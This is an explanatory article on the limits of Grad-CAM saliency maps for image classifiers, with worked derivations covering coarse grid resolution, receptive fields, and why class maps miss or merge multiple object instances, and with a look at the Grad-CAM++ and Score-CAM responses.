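# Limits of Grad-CAM saliency maps: coarse resolution, unseparated instances, and the Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM responses

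## What is a class activation map, and how is it computed?

A class activation map is a heatmap that can be laid over an image to show which regions raised a neural network classifier's score for one class, such as "dog" or "boat". Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced the technique, usually shortened to CAM, in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended it to networks that the original could not handle. Grad-CAM is now the best known of many such methods. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers that create, refine or analyse these maps.

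### From pixels to a class score

These classifiers are mostly convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer holds a set of learned filters, each a small block of numbers. The layer slides every filter across its input and, at each position, multiplies the filter's numbers by the values underneath and adds up the products. Each filter produces a grid of values, called a feature map or channel, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. $A^k$ denotes the k-th feature map, and $A^k_{ij}$ denotes its value in cell (i, j). The network then usually applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

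Later layers take feature maps as input instead of pixels, so their filters can respond to larger and more abstract patterns. Filters progress from detecting edges in the first layers to detecting something like an ear or a wheel near the end. The network also shrinks the grids, often by pooling, which replaces a block of neighbouring cells with a single value. VGG-16, a network used often in this literature, takes in 224×224 pixels, and the grids in its last convolutional layer measure 14×14.

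Networks differ in what follows that layer. VGG-16 passes all the values through several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. ResNet has a simpler design, in which global average pooling (GAP) replaces each feature map with its mean and one linear layer turns the means into class scores. Both networks end with one raw number per class, the class score or logit, $S^c$. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

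Explanation methods mostly use a class's score before softmax. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), who generated artificial images to suit a given class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified this choice by noting that a class's probability after softmax can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

The last thing needed is the gradient, which is the collection of derivatives of $S^c$ with respect to the values inside the network. The derivative for each value is the rate at which the score would change if that value alone rose slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all these derivatives in one backward pass.

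### Pixel gradients and their noise

Simonyan and colleagues followed the gradient all the way back to the pixels. In a linear model, the weight on a pixel measures how much that pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it, and the derivatives with respect to the pixels are that function's weights. For each pixel, they plotted the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels, which produced a saliency map as fine as the image itself.

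These maps look noisy. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes their match with regions a person would pick out as "rough at best" and offers two possible explanations. The scattered bright pixels might be central to the network's decision, or the derivative might fluctuate too fast to mean much at any single point. Smilkov and colleagues had some evidence for the second explanation. When they changed an image too slightly for a person to notice, the network still classified it correctly, but the derivatives at one pixel swung widely. Averaging the maps of many copies of an image, each with random noise added, produced maps that looked cleaner, though Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that they had no ground truth to check them against.

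Pixel-level maps also tend to look similar for different classes. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Guided Backpropagation, a refinement of the pixel gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, to a photograph of a cat and a dog. The map for "tiger cat" was nearly identical to the map for "boxer". Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, attribute this to the noise, which obscures the differences between classes.

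A class activation map combines the feature maps of a late layer, nearly always the last convolutional one, so computing it doesn't require backpropagating all the way to the input pixels. The resulting map is smooth, coarse, and specific to a class. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still describes Grad-CAM as giving up resolution for features that carry more information about the class. Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, the two best-known attempts to improve on Grad-CAM, start from the same coarse feature maps.

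### CAM: reading the weights off the network

Zhou and colleagues observed that a network with GAP already contains the makings of a map. Let $w_k$ be the weight that the final linear layer has learned for channel k and the class in question, and let Z be the number of cells in the grid. Leaving aside a constant bias term, the class score is

$$S^c=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

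Only the order of addition has changed between the two expressions. The bracket on the right is one number per cell, and the grid of those numbers is the class activation map:

$$L_{\text{CAM}}=\sum_k w_k A^k$$

So the mean of the map is the class score. (Zhou and colleagues write GAP as a sum instead of a mean, which makes their map add up to the score; the picture is the same.)

For example, suppose the last layer has two channels on a 2 × 2 grid. Channel 1 is 4 in the top-left cell and 0 elsewhere. Channel 2 is 2 in both bottom cells and 0 in the top cells. Each channel has a mean of 1, so weights of 3 and −1 give a class score of 3 − 1 = 2. Applying the same weights in each cell gives a map with 12 at top left, 0 at top right and −2 in each bottom cell, which also averages 2. The top-left cell raises the class score, and the bottom cells lower it.

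The last step is to enlarge the small grid to the size of the image by interpolation. To get bounding boxes, the rectangles that mark an object's position, Zhou and colleagues kept the cells above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region.

The network must end in GAP and one linear layer. For networks built differently, Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers, added a new convolutional layer and GAP, and trained the result further on the 1.3 million labelled photographs of ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes. This raised the classification error from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG-16's family. For AlexNet, an older network, the error rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and they had to add two more convolutional layers to reverse most of the increase. A map obtained this way explains the altered network rather than the original.

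### Grad-CAM: computing the weights from gradients

Selvaraju and colleagues left the network as it was and used gradients to supply the missing weights. After an ordinary forward pass, they choose a class, backpropagate from its score to the last convolutional layer, and average the derivatives over each channel's cells. That average is the channel weight:

$$w_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\qquad\qquad L_{\text{Grad-CAM}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

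A channel gets a large weight if slightly increasing the values in its cells would, on average, raise the class score a lot. Grad-CAM then takes the weighted sum of the feature maps, applies ReLU, and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

The ReLU sets negative cells to zero, since these often belong to other objects in the scene. When Selvaraju and colleagues left it out, the error in locating ImageNet objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. The procedure takes one forward pass and a partial backward pass. It works for any output with a derivative, so Selvaraju and colleagues could make maps for the words of an image caption as well as for class scores.

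Most later methods also compute a weighted sum of feature maps, usually followed by ReLU, which Eshghi and colleagues give as the common form. The methods differ mainly in how they compute the weights. Grad-CAM++ weights the gradient at each cell before summing, while Score-CAM uses no gradients and runs masked copies of the image through the network to measure how the class score changes.

### Where the two methods coincide

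In a network that ends in GAP and one linear layer, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer gives the CAM map again. Write $w_k$ for the linear layer's weight, as before. Then

$$S^c=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}$$

$$\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\frac{w_k}{Z}\quad\text{in every cell } (i,j)$$

$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\frac{1}{Z}\cdot Z\cdot\frac{w_k}{Z}=\frac{w_k}{Z}$$

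Each Grad-CAM channel weight is CAM's weight divided by the same constant, Z. This constant drops out when the software rescales the map for display, so the two methods then differ only in Grad-CAM's ReLU. In the toy case, the derivative is 3/4 in all four cells of channel 1 and −1/4 in all four cells of channel 2, and the weighted sum in every cell is a quarter of the CAM value. Selvaraju and colleagues prove the equality in an appendix, and Draelos and Carin explain the derivative step more clearly.

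Because the derivative is the same at every cell, averaging it over the grid loses nothing. Objections to Grad-CAM's averaging therefore do not apply to a ResNet at its last convolutional layer. They can apply only where derivatives vary from cell to cell, as they do in VGG-16 with its fully connected layers, or at earlier layers of any network.

### Why the last convolutional layer

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as a compromise. The fully connected layers after it discard spatial information. In earlier layers, each cell depends on a smaller patch of the image (its receptive field), and the channels respond to local patterns that are only weakly related to the class. The researchers made maps for "tiger cat" at successively shallower layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 and found that localisation became steadily worse. Their evidence is a set of pictures for one class,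 but it agrees with the general understanding of what shallow layers compute.

Another reason to use the last convolutional layer in GAP networks is that it is the only layer where the map breaks the class score down exactly by cell. At any earlier layer, further convolutions and ReLUs lie between the feature maps and the score, so the weighted sum is only an approximation.

### Resolution, coverage and separation

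Critics of Grad-CAM often run together three complaints that have different causes and need different remedies.

The plainest limit is low resolution. On a 14×14 grid over a 224-pixel image, each cell covers a square of 16×16 pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues conceded that such a heatmap can highlight the cat without showing why the network chose "tiger cat" over some other cat, because the stripes are too fine for the grid. Their remedy, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the map by a pixel-level one. When they used the maps as a starting point for outlining objects, the results missed bicycles, and they suspected that the frames were too thin for the grid. Zhou and colleagues found that the original GoogLeNet, with a 7×7 grid, located objects less well than their modified version with a 14×14 grid, even though the original was the better classifier. Counting each network's five best guesses, the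 localization error was 49.34% for the original and 43.00% for the modified version. They attributed the difference to the grid, which is plausible, although the modified network also had a new layer and extra training.

Coverage means whether the map highlights every instance of the class. In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) mainly criticized Grad-CAM for poor coverage, since some of the dogs in a photograph of several may be faint or absent in the map. They also made the related criticism that the heatmap often highlights only parts of a single object, such as a stretch of a snake's body. This is a separate problem from missing instances because it can occur when the picture contains only one animal.

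Separation means showing which evidence belongs to which instance. A class activation map has one value per cell for the whole class, so it doesn't assign a bright cell to the left-hand dog or the right-hand one. Selvaraju and colleagues show a captioned photograph in which Grad-CAM highlights every kite and every person, despite their small size, but the map doesn't distinguish the evidence for one person from the evidence for another. A viewer can often match bright patches to instances when the patches lie apart, but has to guess when two animals overlap.

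Improving a map's resolution, its coverage of multiple instances, or its separation of them need not improve the other two. A map with a finer grid might trace one dog's outline exactly and miss the dog beside it, and a map that covers three dogs may show them as a single blob. In the abstract of *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay and colleagues say their method can explain "occurrences of multiple object instances", which could refer to coverage or to separation. Their examples show coverage, with all the dogs appearing in one heatmap for "dog".

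### Faithfulness and localisation

A good class activation map should agree with the object's annotated position, which is called localisation, and with what the network used, which is called faithfulness. *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (Pham, 2023) divides the evaluation of these methods in the same way.

Localisation is easier to measure than faithfulness because people have already drawn boxes around the objects. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the cells above 15% of the map's maximum, drew a box around the largest connected segment, and compared it with the annotated box. Faithfulness has no such annotations, so testing it usually means altering the input. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of an image one at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and checked whether the heatmap ranked the patches in a similar order. Over 2,510 images,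 the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, both well below the 1 that would mean perfect agreement.

Faithfulness to the model and agreement with the annotated box can conflict when a classifier relies on something other than the object. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) examined a model that recognised boats largely by the water. The evidence came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that distributes a model's score backwards over the pixels. The ratio of relevance outside the object's box to relevance inside it was especially high for boats and aeroplanes. According to *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), the dependence on water at the bottom of the picture held for almost all the images in the dataset. A faithful map for this model highlights the water, so it scores worse against the annotated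 box than a map that misrepresents the model by highlighting the hull.

The boat model was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design that is not a neural network, and the neural network in the same comparison generally relied less on the surroundings. But convolutional networks can rely on them too. Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, point out that a learner given only whole-image labels cannot tell a train from the tracks that always accompany it, or a snowmobile from snow. Methods that locate objects from such labels tend to fail on these classes. A heatmap spread over the tracks may therefore locate the train poorly even though it accurately shows what the network used.

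A network can also localise well while relying on a biased cue. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. They then added male nurses and female doctors to the training set. Test accuracy was 82% before the change and 90%, on a more balanced test set, after it. Checking the first network's maps against boxes drawn around each person would not have revealed the bias, because the face lies inside the box.

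## Why do maps from the last convolutional layer lose spatial detail?

A class activation map has one value for each cell of the last convolutional layer, so the size of that layer's grid limits how much detail the map can show. The grid's size depends on the network's strides, where a stride is the number of positions a filter or pooling window moves between outputs. A layer with a stride of 2 halves the grid's width and height. Strides multiply across layers, so after four such layers neighbouring cells are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 pixels apart in the original image.

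VGG-16 has four pooling layers with a stride of 2 before its last convolutional layer. Each one halves the grid's width and height, so a 224×224 image is reduced to 14×14 cells at that layer. ResNet-50 halves its grid five times, which leaves 7×7 cells. Each ResNet-50 cell corresponds to 32×32 pixels, about 2% of the image, and each VGG-16 cell to 16×16 pixels, about 0.5%.

### Enlarging the map adds no information

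To lay the map over the photograph, software usually enlarges it by bilinear interpolation. Each pixel gets a weighted average of the four cells whose centres surround it, and the nearer centres count for more. For a pixel that lies a fraction u of the way from the left-hand centres to the right-hand ones, and a fraction v of the way from the upper centres to the lower ones, the value is

$$M(u,v)=(1-u)(1-v)\,M_{\text{top left}}+u(1-v)\,M_{\text{top right}}+(1-u)v\,M_{\text{bottom left}}+uv\,M_{\text{bottom right}}$$

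For ResNet-50, 49 numbers determine all 50,176 pixels of the heatmap. Interpolation averages these numbers, and an average cannot exceed its largest input, so interpolation never creates a new peak. It also does not use the photograph, so where the edge of a warm patch seems to follow a dog's back, the match comes from the cell values and some luck. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) add in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* that enlargement on this scale introduces artefacts of its own.

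Interpolation also sets a minimum size for anything the map shows. Suppose one cell of a 7×7 map has the value 1 and the rest are 0. After enlargement, the value falls steadily to zero 32 pixels from the cell's centre, so the patch is 64 pixels wide. The 15% threshold that Selvaraju and colleagues used for their boxes cuts the patch 0.85 × 32 ≈ 27 pixels from the centre on each side, which gives a box 54 pixels wide. No object away from the image's border can get a smaller box on this grid.

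### How far apart two objects must be

Consider one row of a 7×7 map. The cell centres lie at 16, 48, 80, 112, 144, 176 and 208 pixels. Suppose two dogs produce these values:

0, 0, 1, 0.4, 1, 0, 0

The enlarged map has peaks at 80 and 144 pixels with a dip at 112, and a viewer sees two patches. Now move the right-hand dog one cell to the left:

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0

Interpolating between two neighboring cells that both have the value 1 gives 1 all the way across, so the two dogs appear as one wide patch. If the values are 1 and 0.8, the map slopes down from the first cell to the second, so it still has only one peak.

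Two peaks in the same row or column need a dimmer cell between them, so on a 7×7 grid with 32-pixel cells they must be at least 64 pixels apart, more than a quarter of the image's width. On VGG-16's 14×14 grid, the minimum is 32 pixels. Diagonally adjacent cells can both be peaks if the other two cells at their shared corner are dimmer, which reduces the minimum to about 45 pixels on the 7×7 grid.

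Objects can be closer together than the two-cell spacing their peaks need, because an object can lie anywhere within its cell. Two small objects 40 pixels apart fall two cells apart if the first lies in the last 8 pixels of its cell, which covers a quarter of the possible positions. Objects 64 pixels apart always fall two cells apart. Even then, the peaks are separate only if the middle cell is dimmer than its neighbours, and it may not be, because it responds to a much larger area of the image than its own 32-pixel square.

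### How much of the image a cell depends on

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width of a cell's receptive field, the region of the image that can affect its value, for a network in which the layers follow one another in a single chain. If layer l has a filter or pooling window $k_l$ positions wide and a stride of $s_l$, the width in pixels is

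$$r=1+\sum_{l}(k_l-1)\prod_{i<l}s_i$$

The product is the spacing, in pixels, of the cells that go into layer l. Each layer therefore widens the field by $k_l-1$ steps of that spacing, and a late layer widens it much more than an early one. VGG-16 uses filters three positions wide and pooling windows two positions wide, in five blocks. The formula gives these widths for a 224-pixel image:

| Block of VGG-16 | Grid | Spacing of cells (pixels) | Receptive field at the block's last convolutional layer (pixels) |
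|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224×224 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 112×112 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 56×56 | 4 | 40 |
| 4 | 28×28 | 8 | 92 |
| 5 | 14×14 | 16 | 196 |

Araujo and colleagues list a receptive field 212 pixels wide for VGG-16, counting the pooling layer after the last convolution. Without that layer, a cell near the middle of the 14×14 grid depends on about 77% of the image, although the square under it covers 0.5%. For ResNet-50 they list 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the image, so each of its 49 cells can in principle respond to every pixel.

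Despite these numbers, a heatmap from ResNet-50 can still be a guide to position, because the pixels near the middle of a receptive field matter far more than those near its edge. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains this by counting paths. In a one-dimensional network whose filters are three positions wide, with every weight equal to 1, five neighbouring inputs have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths to one output after two layers. After three layers, seven inputs have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths. With more layers, the counts approach a bell curve (a Gaussian), and the inputs at the edge contribute almost nothing.

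The width of this bell curve grows with the square root of the number of layers, whereas the theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers. Quadrupling the layers therefore makes the theoretical field about four times as wide but only roughly doubles the effective one. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions about the weights, so Luo and colleagues also measured the effect by setting the gradient to 1 at the central output cell and 0 elsewhere, then backpropagating to the pixels. In a ResNet that labels every part of a street scene, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, while the effective field was about 100 pixels wide before training and about 150 after.

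They did not measure VGG-16 or the standard ResNet-50 classifier, and the ratio may not hold for those networks. But even 150 pixels is more than nine times the 16-pixel spacing of cells in their street-scene network. A bright cell is therefore decent evidence that something nearby raised the class score, but poor evidence that it lies inside the cell's square. An object can also brighten cells whose squares contain none of it, so the bright patch spreads past the object's edge, and the cell between two dogs can be as bright as the cells on top of them.

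CAM divides the class score exactly among the cells of the last convolutional layer's map, but each cell's share comes from a wide region of the image that overlaps with other cells' regions, so the shares can't be assigned exactly to separate parts of the image.

In some networks the heatmap cells are also slightly out of place. Araujo and colleagues give a formula for the centre of each receptive field, and with their figures for ResNet-50 the centres fall at 2, 34, 66 pixels and so on. Ordinary enlargement places the cells at about 16, 48 and 80, so the heatmap sits nearly half a cell too far down and to the right. The padding around the image causes the shift in this version of ResNet-50, and the same calculation for VGG-16 gives no shift.

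### Why not use an earlier layer?

Earlier layers have finer grids. In both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a 224-pixel image passes through layers with 56×56 cells, each corresponding to 4×4 pixels. But in VGG-16, each cell's receptive field in these layers is at most 40 pixels wide, enough for a patch of stripes or the edge of an ear but usually too small for a whole cat. Stripes occur on cats, deckchairs and shirts, and Grad-CAM gives the channel that detects them a single weight, which applies to every striped object in the picture.

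Domeniconi and colleagues describe maps from such layers as noisy and less specific to the class, and illustrate this with maps from a ResNet-18. In *Region-CAM*, Cai and Abhayaratne (2025) saw a similar pattern in maps that sum the positive gradients at each cell. Maps from deep layers showed where the object was, while those from shallow layers showed more of its detail but also more noise. The noise was worse in VGG-16 than in a 38-layer ResNet, and they suggest that VGG-16's max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each block, may be responsible. The comparison is loose, though, because the images shown for the two networks come from different datasets.

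Selvaraju and colleagues found that in a 200-layer ResNet, Grad-CAM maps from most adjacent layers looked much the same, and larger changes appeared where the dimensions of the layers' output changed. This evidence also consists mainly of pictures.

Another way to get a finer grid is to remove the last layers and retrain the rest, as Zhou and colleagues did with GoogLeNet. Localisation improved, but the error rate of the network's top prediction rose from 31.9% to 35.0%, because the layers that coarsen the grid also help to recognise the object. Later methods such as LayerCAM keep the network unchanged and combine maps from several depths.

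### Larger images and vision transformers

The architecture fixes the stride regardless of image size. For a 448×448 image, ResNet-50's last grid has 14×14 cells, and each cell still covers 32 pixels per side. If the same scene is enlarged from 224×224 to 448×448, every object is twice as wide in pixels and spans twice as many cells. Two dogs that were 32 pixels apart are now 64 pixels apart and can produce separate peaks.

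Doubling the width and height of the input image is the simplest way to get a finer map without changing the network, but the convolutions then take about four times as much computation. A network trained on 224-pixel images also receives objects at a scale it wasn't trained on, so its class scores may change, and the finer map explains the prediction for the enlarged image. The original VGG-16 cannot take the larger image at all, because its first fully connected layer has a fixed number of inputs. If the photograph was only 224 pixels wide and high to begin with, enlarging it spreads the same detail over more cells without adding any.

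Vision transformers have an equivalent of this convolutional grid. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Its layers then use attention, which lets each token use information from every other. Eshghi and colleagues explain that these patch tokens replace the feature map in explanation methods. A 224×224-pixel image gives 14×14 tokens with 16×16-pixel patches, the same as VGG-16's last grid, and 7×7 tokens with 32×32-pixel patches.

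In a plain vision transformer, the number of patches stays the same from the first layer to the last, so no earlier layer has a finer grid. Some later designs, such as Swin, start with small patches and merge them in deeper layers, which brings back the trade-off between depth and spatial detail. Attention also lets a token carry information from the far side of the image, so the area a cell depends on extends at least as far beyond its square as in a convolutional network. Eshghi and colleagues list aligning tokens with pixels among the remaining difficulties.

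### Small objects and lesions

The map's coarse resolution matters little when a dog fills half the photograph, but the smallest patch the map can show may be much larger than a small object.

Suppose a skin lesion measures 20 pixels across in a 224-pixel image and is centred in one cell of ResNet-50's grid. In the best case, only that cell lights up, but the 15% threshold still gives a box 54 pixels wide. A box passes ImageNet's localisation test if its overlap with the annotated box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Here the overlap is 20² / 54², or about 14%, so the map fails even though it is perfectly centred. On a 14×14 grid, the box would be 27 pixels wide and the map would just pass. On the 7×7 grid, a square object has to be about 39 pixels wide before any centred map can pass.

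Shrinking the image before it enters the network makes this worse. If a photograph 2,240 pixels wide is shrunk to 224, a 200-pixel lesion becomes 20 pixels wide, and each cell of the 7×7 map covers 320 of the photograph's pixels in each direction. A doctor could study the lesion's border in the photograph, but the heatmap has one value for the lesion and the healthy skin around it.

Domeniconi and colleagues give a similar medical example. A dermatologist may need to judge whether a lesion's border is irregular, which can be a sign of malignancy, and a heatmap that highlights the general area of the mole does not help with this. They did not test this argument on dermatologists or on images of lesions. In pathology, where the evidence can be as small as a dividing cell, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) likewise places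 CAM and Grad-CAM among the coarser heatmap methods.

Cai and Abhayaratne tested CAM on a related task, tracing the outlines of everyday objects. They compared outlines made from CAM maps of the PASCAL VOC training images with outlines drawn by people. The average overlap, calculated as in the box test but pixel by pixel, was 46.51%. Their method, which also draws on earlier layers, reached 60.12%. The gain can't be attributed to finer resolution alone, because their method also fills in parts of objects that CAM misses.

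A network can detect detail that its coarse map doesn't show. Domeniconi and colleagues built a test set of circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. They made some of the shapes very small, but the four networks they trained still classified about 99% of the test images correctly. Each cell in ResNet-50's last layer holds 2,048 channel values, which together can record a good deal about a small shape, such as whether it has a ragged edge. The class activation map reduces these values to one number, their weighted sum. So a network may detect and use a ragged edge while the map shows only a highlighted patch there.

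### Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM keep the grid

People normally apply Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM to the last convolutional layer too. Both methods change only the channel weights, so the weighted sum of the 7×7 feature maps is still a 7×7 heatmap. Score-CAM computes its weights by masking the image with enlarged feature maps, so its masks are as blurred as the heatmaps.

Better weights can dim the cell between two dogs or brighten a cell that Grad-CAM left dark, and a second peak may then appear. But the new peak must lie on the same grid, at least 64 pixels from the first along a row in ResNet-50.

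## Why does a class map fail to tell one instance from another?

The network computes one "dog" score for the whole photograph, and a class activation map shows only how strongly each cell supports that score. On a finer grid, two neighbouring dogs could produce two clear peaks, but the map still wouldn't show which evidence came from which dog.

Grad-CAM starts from the network's score for a class, so it can produce separate maps for a dog and a cat in the same photograph. Two dogs share a single "dog" score, so Grad-CAM produces one map for both. Training doesn't push the network to keep the dogs apart either, because a photograph of one dog has the same label as a photograph of three. Object detectors give each box its own score, and methods that explain a single detection start from that score.

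### Rearranging the cells

In a GAP network, the class score is the mean of the CAM map, apart from a constant, and a mean doesn't depend on the order of the numbers. Shuffling the cells of the last convolutional layer, so that each cell keeps its channel values but moves to a new place in the grid, therefore leaves every class score unchanged. The gradient also stays the same, because the derivative for channel k is $w_k/Z$ in every cell.

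Whether two cells belong to the same dog depends partly on where they lie and what is between them. The score and its gradient are the same however the cells are arranged, so they do not indicate which cells form one object. The heatmap keeps each cell's position, and a viewer can use it to guess where one dog stops and the next begins, but that guess depends on the photograph and on knowing what dogs look like.

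The shuffle applies only to the final grid. Rearranging pieces of the photograph would change the feature maps themselves, because the convolutional layers combine neighbouring pixels.

### Two dogs on a 4×4 grid

Suppose the last convolutional layer of a GAP network has 16 cells and three channels. A large dog fills four cells at the top left, a small dog fills the cell in the top right corner, and grass fills the lower half, leaving three cells empty.

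| Channel | Active cells | Value in those cells | Mean over 16 cells | Weight for "dog" | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (large dog) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 (small dog) | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 (grass) | 8 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The score for "dog" is 2.0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.0. In the CAM map, each dog cell has the value 2 × 4 = 8 and each grass cell has −0.5 × 2 = −1. Grad-CAM's weights are a sixteenth of CAM's, and its ReLU sets the grass to zero. With the constant factor removed, the Grad-CAM map is

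$$\begin{pmatrix}8&8&0&8\\8&8&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The map covers both dogs completely and with equal brightness, although one occupies four times as many cells as the other. But the five bright cells have identical values and no label showing which dog each cell belongs to. Swapping the small dog's cell with the empty cell to its left would join the five bright cells into one patch without changing the score of 2.0 or any derivative. Five one-cell dogs or one long dog could also give this score.

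Channels 1 and 2 each respond to a different dog only because the example is so simple. Real channels respond to patterns such as fur or ears, and two dogs of the same breed would activate many of the same ones. If a single channel with a weight of 2 had the value 4 in all five dog cells instead, the score and the map would be the same.

Someone could divide the score between the dogs by outlining them by hand. Each dog cell adds 8/16 = 0.5, so the large dog's cells add 2.0 and the small dog's cell adds 0.5. But the map doesn't provide these outlines, and in a real network the division would be approximate because the receptive field of a cell on one dog can include part of the other.

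In VGG-16, rearranging the cells does change the score, because the first fully connected layer has a separate weight for each position. The gradient therefore varies from cell to cell. But VGG-16 also has only one score for "dog", and its map has one value per cell, so the map doesn't show which dog a cell belongs to either.

### Missed instances in networks with uneven gradients

The toy map covers both dogs, so the lack of separation can't explain why Grad-CAM sometimes leaves a dog out. Chattopadhyay and colleagues blame the averaging of the gradient. They imagine a network with 80 cells in its last grid and three feature maps, each responding to a different part of the evidence for an object. The maps have the value 1 in 15, 4 and 2 cells respectively, and 0 elsewhere. The derivative is assumed to follow the same pattern, 1 where a map is active and 0 where it isn't. Averaging over all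 80 cells gives channel weights of

$$w_1=\frac{15}{80},\qquad w_2=\frac{4}{80},\qquad w_3=\frac{2}{80}$$

The area that only the third channel covers then has 2/15, or about 13%, of the brightness of the area that only the first covers. That is just below the 15% threshold Selvaraju and colleagues used for their boxes, so thresholding would remove this part of the evidence. Several dogs seen from different angles may activate different channels, and a dog whose channels cover small areas would fade in the same way.

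Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduce the pattern of derivatives "without loss of generality", but no GAP network with one linear layer fits it, at least at the last convolutional layer. In the two-dog example, the derivative is 2/16 = 1/8 in all 16 cells of channel 2, including the 15 cells where the channel is zero. If it were 1/8 only in the active cells, channel 1 would get a weight of 1/32 and channel 2 a weight of 1/128, and the small dog would be a quarter as bright as the large one. In the actual GAP network, the two dogs are equally bright. A dog's small footprint therefore can't explain why it is missing from a ResNet map made at the usual layer.

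VGG-16 is different because it has more layers between its last feature maps and the class score, starting with a max pooling layer. Slightly raising a value that isn't the largest in its 2×2 block doesn't change the score, so that value's derivative is zero. This makes the gradient uneven, but it doesn't by itself give small footprints a lower average, because the largest value in the block receives the block's whole derivative.

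The fully connected layers matter more. They have different weights for different positions, and VGG-16 applies a ReLU after each of the first two. A unit whose ReLU outputs zero passes no gradient back. If the active units are mainly those that respond to the dogs in this photograph, the derivatives may be large on the dogs and small elsewhere, much as Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume. The channels that respond to a small dog would then have a small average derivative. The design doesn't guarantee this pattern, though, because each unit in the first fully connected layer connects to every position and can pass a positive or negative derivative to any of them.

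Averaging can even remove a dog that strongly raised the score. Suppose a single fully connected layer follows a grid of 16 cells, and one channel has the value 4 in the small dog's cell and zero elsewhere. Let the layer's weight for "dog" be 0.5 at that cell and −0.04 at each of the other 15. The channel adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the score. Its Grad-CAM weight is

$$w=\frac{0.5-15\times0.04}{16}=\frac{-0.1}{16}\approx-0.006$$

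The weight is negative, so the ReLU turns the cell dark unless other channels light it up. The 15 negative weights had no effect on the score, because they multiplied zeros, but they made the average negative. Draelos and Carin note more generally that averaging the gradient blurs out sign changes between positions. The footprint doesn't affect the average in this example, because the weights of a single fully connected layer are the same for every photograph. The average depends on the photograph only if something nonlinear, such as the ReLUs in VGG-16, comes between the feature maps and the score.

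The same problems can arise at earlier layers of a ResNet. The opening figure in *Grad-CAM++* shows two photographs in which some dogs are clearer with the new method, whereas Grad-CAM missed none of the kites in Selvaraju and colleagues' photograph. These examples were chosen, so they don't show how often the problems cause Grad-CAM to miss an instance.

### Dim instances in any network

In any architecture, an instance can also be faint because the network responded to it weakly. The dog may be blurred, partly hidden or turned away from the camera. Draelos and Carin note that classifiers tend to focus on small, distinctive parts of objects, so if the dog's face is out of sight, most of the evidence the network relies on may be missing.

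If channel 2 in the two-dog example were 0.5 on the small dog instead of 4, the map would be 1 there and 8 on the large dog. Software normally divides the map by its maximum before colouring it, so the small dog would have a brightness of 0.125. This is below both the 15% threshold for Grad-CAM boxes and the 20% threshold that Zhou and colleagues used for CAM. On most colour scales, the small dog would be hard to distinguish from the background.

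Removing the large dog and leaving its cells empty doesn't change the small dog's features, but the small dog's cell is now the brightest in the map, so the software shows it at full brightness. The class score falls from about 1.6 to −0.4. Rescaling therefore hides a weak instance beside a strong one and can make the same weak instance look like strong evidence when it is alone. Printing the map's maximum and the class score beside the heatmap would expose both effects. Lowering the threshold might recover the faint dog but would also let in more of the background.

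A cell's value is a weighted sum of its channels, so evidence against the class can cancel evidence for it. If a cat sits in front of the small dog, a cat channel with a value of 4 and a weight of −2 for "dog" contributes −8 to the cell. This cancels the dog's +8 on the map, even though the network detected the dog's features at full strength.

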